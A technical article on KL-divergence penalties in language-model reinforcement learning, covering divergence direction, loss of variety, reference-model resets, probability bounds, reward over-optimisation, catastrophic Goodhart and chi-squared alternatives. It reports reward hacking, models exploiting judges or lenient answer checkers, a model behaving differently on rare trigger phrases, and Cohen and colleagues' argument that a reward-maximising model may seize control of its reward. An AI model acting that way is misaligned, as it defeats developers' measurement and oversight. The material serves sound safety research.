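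In 2026 some developers instead kept only the short-range limits. According to Lambert's lecture, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty towards a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested such a penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. The failures they most needed to prevent came from a mismatch between the model being trained and the slightly different version that had generated its responses. Such mismatches accumulate over tasks with many turns, so newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This keeps the training data relevant to the current model but doesn't keep that model close to π0.

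## Choosing the direction of the divergence and the reference model

A developer who adds a KL penalty has to decide whether to average over the outputs of the fine-tuned model or the reference model, and which earlier model to use as the reference. The first choice sets the direction of the divergence, which determines whether the model is penalised more for losing an old behaviour than for gaining a new one. The reference determines which behaviours count as old.

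### Dropping a behaviour and adding one

Suppose a model can respond to a vague request either by answering it or by asking what the user means. If the reference model asks 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model asks 0.1% of the time, training has almost removed a behaviour. If those rates are swapped, training has added one.

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
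| Dropping a behaviour: (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001) | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Adding a behaviour: (0.999, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.5) | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.21 nats |

The lost questions add little to the reverse KL, like the disappearing "No" in the Yes-or-No example, because the reverse KL averages over responses that now rarely include them. An added behaviour instead adds little to the forward KL and more to the reverse KL.

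The reverse KL protects rare behaviours even less. If fine-tuning removes a behaviour of probability p and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged, the reverse KL is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.01 nats for something the reference model does 1% of the time. Raising a behaviour from one response in 100,000 to one in 100 adds about 0.06 nats of reverse KL, but only 0.01 of forward KL. Lambert, in *Regularization*, also describes the reverse KL as a large penalty on putting substantial probability where the reference model puts little. The reverse KL therefore suits a developer who mainly wants to keep new behaviours out, and the forward KL is better when the main aim is to preserve existing ones.

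The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats both changes alike. It compares each model with the average of the two, m = (π + π0)/2:

JS(π, π0) = ½ KL(π||m) + ½ KL(π0||m).

It can never exceed ln 2, however different the models are, so once they are far apart, further drift costs almost nothing extra.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a penalty while training Llama 2 and Mistral models to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The training set had about 20,000 graded answers. The penalty reduced the average gap between the estimates and the actual accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points, while the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones hardly changed. They found neither direction of the KL divergence sufficient, and chose Jensen–Shannon because it performed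 best, not because theory favoured it.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate but reduces the variety of its correct solutions. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this on problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. A program checked each response and identified its solution. The researchers calculated the chance that two correct responses to the same problem gave different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning objectives on five kinds of problem, and this chance fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the objectives, it did so for as few as 22.

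Much stronger models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs correctly in all eight attempts, but 95% of pairs of attempts at the same graph produced the same colouring.

A common explanation is that the reverse KL is the cause. The textbook illustration fits a single bell curve to a target distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL from the curve to the target places the curve on one peak, because a wider curve would put probability in the valley between them. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, because missing either would make the divergence large. Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) apply this account to reasoning models.

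Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write SQL database queries. For their own method, they sampled eight answers to each training problem from the reference model. Problems with at least six correct answers went into a rehearsal set, where the algorithm ignored the reward and penalised only divergence from the reference model, computed on that model's stored correct answers. On the harder problems, the algorithm used only the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, or in at least one of several.

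| Training | Familiar SQL test, 1 attempt | Familiar SQL test, 16 attempts | Other SQL test, 16 attempts | Maths, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon with rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

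On the SQL test most like the training data, the reverse KL preserved as much as the forward KL. The forward KL's advantage appeared on tests less like the training data, especially in maths, where the model with a reverse KL penalty did worse than the one with no penalty. But the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions also included rehearsal on problems the model could already solve, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction.

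The α-divergences, a family of measures between the two KL divergences, give a better test of direction. As Li and colleagues moved α towards the forward KL, the score on the other SQL test rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and then to 83.6. The maths scores showed no steady trend. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses a different training method, found that the reverse KL worked better for maths with a small Qwen model, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs too random.

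Variety on the familiar test fell furthest in the row without a penalty, which makes that row the hardest to explain on the usual account. A reverse KL penalty can't be causing a loss that also happens without it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly found that variety declined continuously without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy.

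### What the objective asks for

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual account more directly. The textbook illustration fits a curve with one peak to a target with two, which it cannot match. A language model can have many peaks, and if it can match the target, the target itself minimises the divergence in both directions. How varied the model's outputs are at that minimum then depends on how varied the target is.

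With a reverse KL penalty, the target is the exponential tilt of the reference model. With a forward KL penalty it is a different distribution. Raising π(y) slightly changes the penalised objective at the rate r(y) + βπ0(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving some probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Writing Λ for the common rate gives

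π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the earlier example with three responses, the two formulas give these results.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
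| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

With the forward KL, the rare response C becomes common at a higher β than with the reverse KL, and at β = 0.25 the reference model's usual response, A, keeps more of its probability. But lowering β concentrates the distribution on C under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies a response's odds under the reverse KL by e^100, or more than 10^43.

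Like the exponential tilt, the forward KL formula keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards. Correct answers usually have the same reward, so a penalty in either direction can at most preserve the variety the reference model already has among them.

The same reasoning explains why supervised fine-tuning forgets old abilities even though it minimises a forward KL. That divergence runs from the training data to the model, so it covers only what the data contain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that puts weight w on an old behaviour and 1 − w on a new one. If the two never overlap and the data contain only the new behaviour, the forward KL includes the term −log(1 − w), which is smallest when w is zero. The reverse KL in this analysis preserves the old behaviour,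 but its target contains that behaviour, so the comparison changes both the target and the direction. A forward KL penalty towards the reference model also has the old behaviour in its target.

### How training loses variety that the optimum would keep

Training doesn't always reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2", so the optimum would have kept both answers in their original proportions. Across several values of β, however, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty produced a model that gave only one answer, usually "1", which the original model gave more often.

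d'Aliberti and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce this result. A solution with a small lead appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often, which increases its lead. Suppose a model produces two correct solutions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and is otherwise wrong. If each response has its own logit, the average update raises that logit in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward is 0.5, so the logits rise in the ratio 0.15 to 0.10, and the more common solution pulls ahead. A solution that has become very rare seldom appears in a sample, so training has little chance to restore it. A KL penalty pushes back as the proportions change, but only weakly when β is small.

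In late 2026, Huang, Xu and Li reported in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that such narrowing can eventually ruin accuracy too. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, one with a KL penalty and another with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. With every recipe, accuracy on a difficult maths test first rose and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to probability concentrating on a single strategy. They prove that neither penalty prevents this concentration at the optimum if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β. Such gaps can arise even when every correct answer earns the same reward, because one strategy may succeed more often. For example, success rates of 90% and 80% give a gap of 0.1, which is 100 times β when β is 0.001.

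If the target is the problem, one remedy is to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues choose one good response z that the reference model finds probable, and give every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β [log π0(z) − log π0(y)].

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference for z, so all good responses are equally probable at the optimum. With this change, the model produced "1" and "2" about equally often in many runs of the two-answer task, and the change worked with either direction of the KL divergence. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each correct solution that the model discovers, and train on all of them equally. This increased accuracy and variety, but it requires a program that can tell solutions apart.

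### Fixed and moving reference models

In most implementations, the reference model stays fixed for the whole run. According to Lambert, it is usually the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A penalty towards an instruction-tuned model preserves that model's behaviour, including any changes instruction tuning made to the pretrained model.

A developer can also adapt the model lightly before freezing it as the reference, as in the self-distillation experiment on simple facts. The penalty then does not tend to undo what the model learned in the adaptation, but it also preserves any side effects.

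In long runs, a fixed reference can almost stop the model from learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term may dominate the loss as training progresses, which shrinks the updates. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimiser. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar resets while rewarding shorter answers, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

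Each reset also discards the earlier limit on drift. Suppose training reaches the optimum before every reset. The first stage multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. The next stage does the same to the result, so after i stages

πi(y) = π0(y) exp(i × r(y)/β) / Zi,

where Zi makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum for a penalty of β/i towards the original model, so the original's influence fades as resets accumulate. In the three-response example with β = 1, no stage moves the model more than about 0.3 nats from its current reference. After four stages, however, the model is 3.7 nats from the original and gives response C 84% of the time.

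*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference model with applying a penalty of β/i towards the original model. The two methods have the same optimum at each stage, but resets worked better in practice. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the model close to the previous stage's outputs, where the reward model was still reliable. How far the model drifts from the original may therefore matter less than how it gets there, at least for the reward, but the distance still matters for any behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

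Results from a related method suggest that how the reference model is updated also matters. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation in which a copy of the model sees extra feedback and acts as a teacher. Unlike a penalty's reference model, the teacher supplies the learning signal, but it too can stay fixed or follow the model during training. Moving the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the current model's at every step lowered the average score on five tests from 67.4% before training to 65.3%. Moving them 40% of the way every ten steps, which is about the same overall rate, raised it to 71.8%. A frozen teacher gave 71.9%, and replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9%. A teacher updated at every step can pick up the model's latest errors and immediately reinforce them.

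The reference that changes most often is the model that generated the current batch of responses. A penalty for diverging from it doesn't limit the total drift, and neither does PPO's limit on each update. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this reference for models trained from scratch, which have no earlier behaviour to preserve. When the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO collapsed without the penalty, and its error rose during training.

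### Reasoning models with and without the penalty

Many 2025 recipes for training reasoning models had no penalty for diverging from the starting model. DAPO was an influential example, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) says DAPO omitted the penalty on the grounds that divergence from the starting model is acceptable when training a model to reason.

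A model that learns to check its work and try several approaches has to write text that the starting model would rarely produce. If the penalty is summed over tokens, it can also become large for long responses even when β is small. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 500 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, half the usual reward for a correct answer. In Li and colleagues' SQL experiments, the model learned no more than it did with DAPO when the reverse KL coefficient was above 0.02.

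Developers also have less need of the penalty as a safeguard against a faulty reward when a program checks the final answer against a known solution. A reward model can give high scores to nonsense, but such a program is harder to fool. Lambert describes these verifiable rewards as much less prone to over-optimisation. His lecture shows an OLMo 2 model trained for about a million episodes with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to zero. The reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

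An answer checker measures performance only on the training task, however. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, and found that those with a KL penalty did worse on reasoning at most points in training but consistently better on general benchmarks than those without one. A developer building a specialised maths solver might drop the penalty and accept weaker general performance, but one building a general assistant has more reason to keep it or to train on other tasks as well. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty because the researchers found it a stronger and more stable way to maintain variety than DAPO's other techniques or a change in sampling temperature.

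The 2026 agent recipes GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax also omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model; GLM-5 does so to speed up improvement. Lambert nevertheless sees regularisation returning, this time to limit drift from the distribution that generated the samples. TMax showed no instability on tasks with fewer than five turns, but instability increased beyond ten turns.

One of the new methods, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, ignores tokens based on a direct estimate of how far the next-token distribution has moved since the model generated the response. PPO's usual ratio is a noisier measure of this change. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, far outside the usual limit, although the rise moves only 0.0009 of the total probability.

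## What a small divergence guarantees and what it leaves open

Suppose a developer knows the exact reverse KL, K, of a fine-tuned model from the reference model, and wants to know how often the fine-tuned model might do something that the reference model almost never did. K sets an upper bound on that frequency, but the bound is reassuring only when K is quite small.

### A ceiling on rare events

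Let S be any set of responses, such as all those that explain how to make a poison. The reference model produces a response in S with probability p, and the fine-tuned model does so with probability q. Now ignore everything about a response except whether it belongs to S. By the chain rule, the divergence between the full distributions equals the divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions, plus the average divergence within the two groups. The second part is never negative, so grouping outcomes cannot raise the KL divergence. Therefore

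q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

Splitting up the logarithms gives

q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln[1/(1 − p)] − H(q) ≤ K,

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The middle term is never negative, and H(q) is never more than ln 2, its value when q is one half. Dropping the middle term and replacing H(q) with ln 2 leaves

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

If p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8. With K = 1, the ceiling is 1.69/13.8, or about 12%, and solving the exact inequality lowers it to 9.5%. Making the event certain takes only 13.8 nats, the divergence of the filtered distribution that keeps only responses in S.

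A divergence of one nat is enough to raise the probability of a set of responses S from one in a million to about one in ten. The probability gets near this ceiling only if almost all of the divergence comes from making S more likely. Fine-tuning that mostly changes tone makes the model diverge in other ways, but training that rewards responses in S can concentrate the divergence there.

### Common events and Pinsker's inequality

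For events that are already common, Pinsker's inequality is more useful. For every set of responses S,

|q − p| ≤ √(K/2).

At K = 0.02, no probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, so a model that used to refuse a type of request half the time now refuses between 40% and 60% of the time. The same limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. In the Yes-or-No example, K was 0.082, which allows a change of up to 0.203, and the actual change was 0.2. Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing once K reaches 2, because the limit is then at least 1 and no probability can change by more than that.

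### How the ceiling rises with length

Both limits use the divergence over whole responses, which adds up token by token. The table shows what happens to a one-in-a-million event if the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token.

| Length of response | K | Ceiling from the formula | Exact ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 nats | 5% | 0.16% |
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 12% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | 77% | 76% |

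The formula is loose for very small K because of the ln 2 term, but it is nearly exact at 10 nats. At that divergence, the upper bound is high enough that the rare event could have become the usual one.

The problem is worse for agents, whose actions change the situations they face later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes training a controller to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the original controller's actions but takes patients far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on actions, averaged over steps, the best health score was −73,400, slightly worse than the original controller's −72,600. A KL penalty on the joint distribution of situations and actions raised it to −48,900. The two penalties are equivalent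 for a chatbot that writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Inputs outside the average

K is usually an average over prompts as well. If the average is 0.01 nats, prompts of a type that makes up a thousandth of the comparison set could have an average divergence of 10 nats. Prompts missing from the set could have any divergence. So a model could behave exactly like the original on every test but quite differently whenever a prompt contains some unusual phrase.

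If users send the same mix of prompts as the comparison set contains, prompts that are rare in the set are also rare in use, and the average divergence in use is the same as in the set, K. The guarantee survives a moderate mismatch. If no type of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the comparison set, the average divergence in use is at most c × K. This doesn't help against an attacker who looks for the unusual phrase and then sends it every time.

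In practice, penalising a trained network for diverging on some inputs tends to limit its divergence on similar inputs too. In the self-distillation experiment on simple facts, a penalty computed on the training text also protected the model's knowledge of facts that the text never mentioned. But no value of K guarantees this.

### Small divergences with large consequences

The KL divergence does not measure the consequences of a response. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats to the divergence. If the event is an agent deleting a company's files, this small increase in the penalty comes with a thousandfold increase in expected damage.

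Researchers have mostly studied this problem through reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a model's measured reward while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

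They used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They computed the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 60,000 responses costs only about 10 nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − β d) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

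where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL coefficient). Both curves rise and then fall. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a KL figure that is safe for one method says little about another.

Almost all these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the proxy score at a given divergence went up, but the gold score again depended only on the divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. A penalty can still be convenient, because a penalised run may settle at a moderate divergence without anyone having to choose when to stop.

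Later work has mostly agreed with them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned from the scores of a 14-billion-weight judge, and a stronger model checked the results. The Llama model exploited the judge to a similar degree at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

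How much divergence is safe depends on how good the reward model is, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A model at a divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K) in average true reward, or two standard deviations for 2 nats. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the gain can grow only as fast as √(ln M). Together, the two limits make the achievable gain roughly proportional to

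√min(ln M, K).

A sensible divergence budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the divergence.

Experiments testing the formula used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no noise, the √(ln M) curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a new one, so it is still unknown how well the formula predicts reinforcement learning runs.

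Another response is to repair the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. In their method, a language model periodically reads the responses and writes new penalties for the tricks it finds. This allowed longer training and gave better final results.

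### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a small KL divergence limits the damage. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether the damage is limited depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

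"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. One way to construct such a model is to pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Because each of these responses has a reward above t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

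Suppose the original model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The average rises by about the same amount if the probability of rewards above a million is raised to one in 100,000, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), adding 10 points in this way would require a divergence of close to 10 nats, whatever the threshold.

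If the heavy tail comes from the error X and not from V, the new model gets its enormous reward from rare responses that the reward model overrates, while its average true value stays about the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value under the optimal distribution grows without limit as the KL coefficient falls towards zero.

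To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points, so a model trying to exploit the reward this way would gain very little for a large divergence.

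So the theorem doesn't seem to describe these reward models. It also proves only that such distributions exist, not that training will find them. A bounded reward avoids the problem, because Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the average can change. But capping the reward makes it less accurate when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as they are in stock trading.

Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell, which should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that the features a reward model overrates tend to make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works.

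### Chi-squared penalties

Because the KL divergence uses the logarithm of π/π0, it grows slowly even when a response becomes vastly more probable. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. Let

C = E[π(y)/π0(y)],

averaged over responses from π. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, though some papers halve it. In the Yes-or-No example the ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, so C is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.16.

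A limit on C gives much stronger guarantees. For a rare event, q² ≤ C × p. If C is at most 2.72, the reverse KL is at most 1 nat, but a one-in-a-million event can now reach only 0.16% instead of 9.5%. The average of any quantity can change by at most the square root of C − 1 times its standard deviation under the reference model. In the heavy-tailed example the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 15 points requires C to be above 300, however the model achieves it. (If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, this guarantee is lost as well.)

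Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) rely on a similar fact about reward models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A reward model learns from responses that the reference model wrote, so its errors on those responses are small. Its average error on responses from π can be larger, by a factor of up to √C. Penalising C therefore penalises a model for producing responses on which the reward model is unreliable.

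χPO replaces ln(π/π0) in the DPO loss with π/π0 + ln(π/π0) and limits how large the resulting differences can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best distribution under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by about e^10, or 22,000, compared with about 11 under χPO's combined penalty.

"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO with a response that the data never covered and the reward model scores wrongly. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the reference model gives this response a probability of 1 in 20,000. The response is worthless, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1, and correctly gives a safe alternative 0.5. With β = 0.01, DPO puts almost all the probability on the worthless response, while χPO puts at most about 1% on it.

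They also trained a model with a billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the first row, the two methods perform about equally well. χPO degrades much less than DPO when β is too low or training goes on too long, partly because the same β keeps the model closer to the reference under χPO.

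Laidlaw and colleagues reached a chi-squared penalty by another route. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward on the original model's behaviour. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))].

If r is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and C is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If C is 5, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. For agents, C has to account for the situations they reach as well as the actions they take. In the paper's RLHF experiment, the original model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and the best KL penalty to 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. A well-chosen KL coefficient therefore worked nearly as well, but choosing it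 required measuring the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

### When the reference model is the weak point

Every guarantee so far compares the new model with the reference model, so it is only as good as the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is a serious weakness when the reference is a model trained to imitate people. The penalty keeps the new model close to the imitation rather than to the people developers trust.

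A model can be close to an imitator of people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand but otherwise matches them. The imitator is a good one, since KL(people ‖ imitator) is 0.001 nats. A new model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(new model ‖ people) is infinite because the new model sometimes takes an action that people never take.

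This would matter little if the imitator's mistakes were rare and harmless. The rest of the argument is meant to show that a reward-seeking model can build on them:

1. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do. It has to give some probability to actions that they would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
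3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator prefers simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

A policy with nearly maximal reward can therefore be close to the imitator in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues add that such a policy is often dangerous when the reward is imperfect, for example because the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of the reward itself.

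They prove a version of this for an ideal imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable explanation of its data and halves the initial weight for each extra bit of program length. One such explanation is the rule "behave like these people until something unprecedented happens, then maximise reward". Until that event, the rule fits the data exactly as well as "behave like these people", so no amount of data lowers its weight relative to the other rule's. If it takes 20 more bits to write down, its weight stays at least 2^−20 of the other rule's, or about one millionth. Switching to it produces a KL divergence of about 13.9 nats, almost the same as making a one-in-a-million event certain. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

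Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and a simulated student. The model in training played a teacher, and its reward was the positivity of the student's replies. A hard limit kept the total divergence over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats. That is at most 0.08 nats per token, well below the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns, further silence becomes more likely under the reference model as well. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was as common or more so, which is why they advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. When GPT-3.5 compared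 conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the claim that high-reward policies are simple. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and many developers use an instruction-tuned reference model, which is no longer a pure imitator.

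*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines training with answer checkers that accept some wrong solutions. It describes a KL penalty as pulling a model towards the reference model's mix of honest and cheating answers among those the checker accepts. In one setting, training without the penalty produced less cheating than that mix. Adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 cancelled the improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

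Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence and changing the reference. Replacing the KL divergence with a limit on total variation, for instance, would be worse even with a perfect reference, because it would let a model give positive probability to actions the reference never takes. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, so a model within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the model asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical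 version for language models.

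## Estimating the divergence when all responses cannot be enumerated

Every bound on what a fine-tuned model might do depends on K, the reverse KL over whole responses. Nobody can compute K exactly for two large language models, because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000^100, or about 10^518, responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each has its own probability under both models.

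A sum with that many terms can still be manageable if the terms follow a simple pattern. Amini and colleagues mention efficient algorithms for deterministic finite-state automata, simple text generators with a limited number of internal states, where the text so far determines the current state. But Cortes and colleagues proved in 2008 that even for finite-state generators, computing the KL divergence is hard in general if the same text can arise through several sequences of states. A language model's internal values depend on all the preceding text, so there is even less reason to expect an efficient algorithm.

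### What a program can compute exactly

Only 150,000 tokens can follow any given text, so a program can run both models on the text and compute the per-token divergence exactly from their full lists of next-token probabilities. Running each model once over a finished response gives these lists for every position in it.

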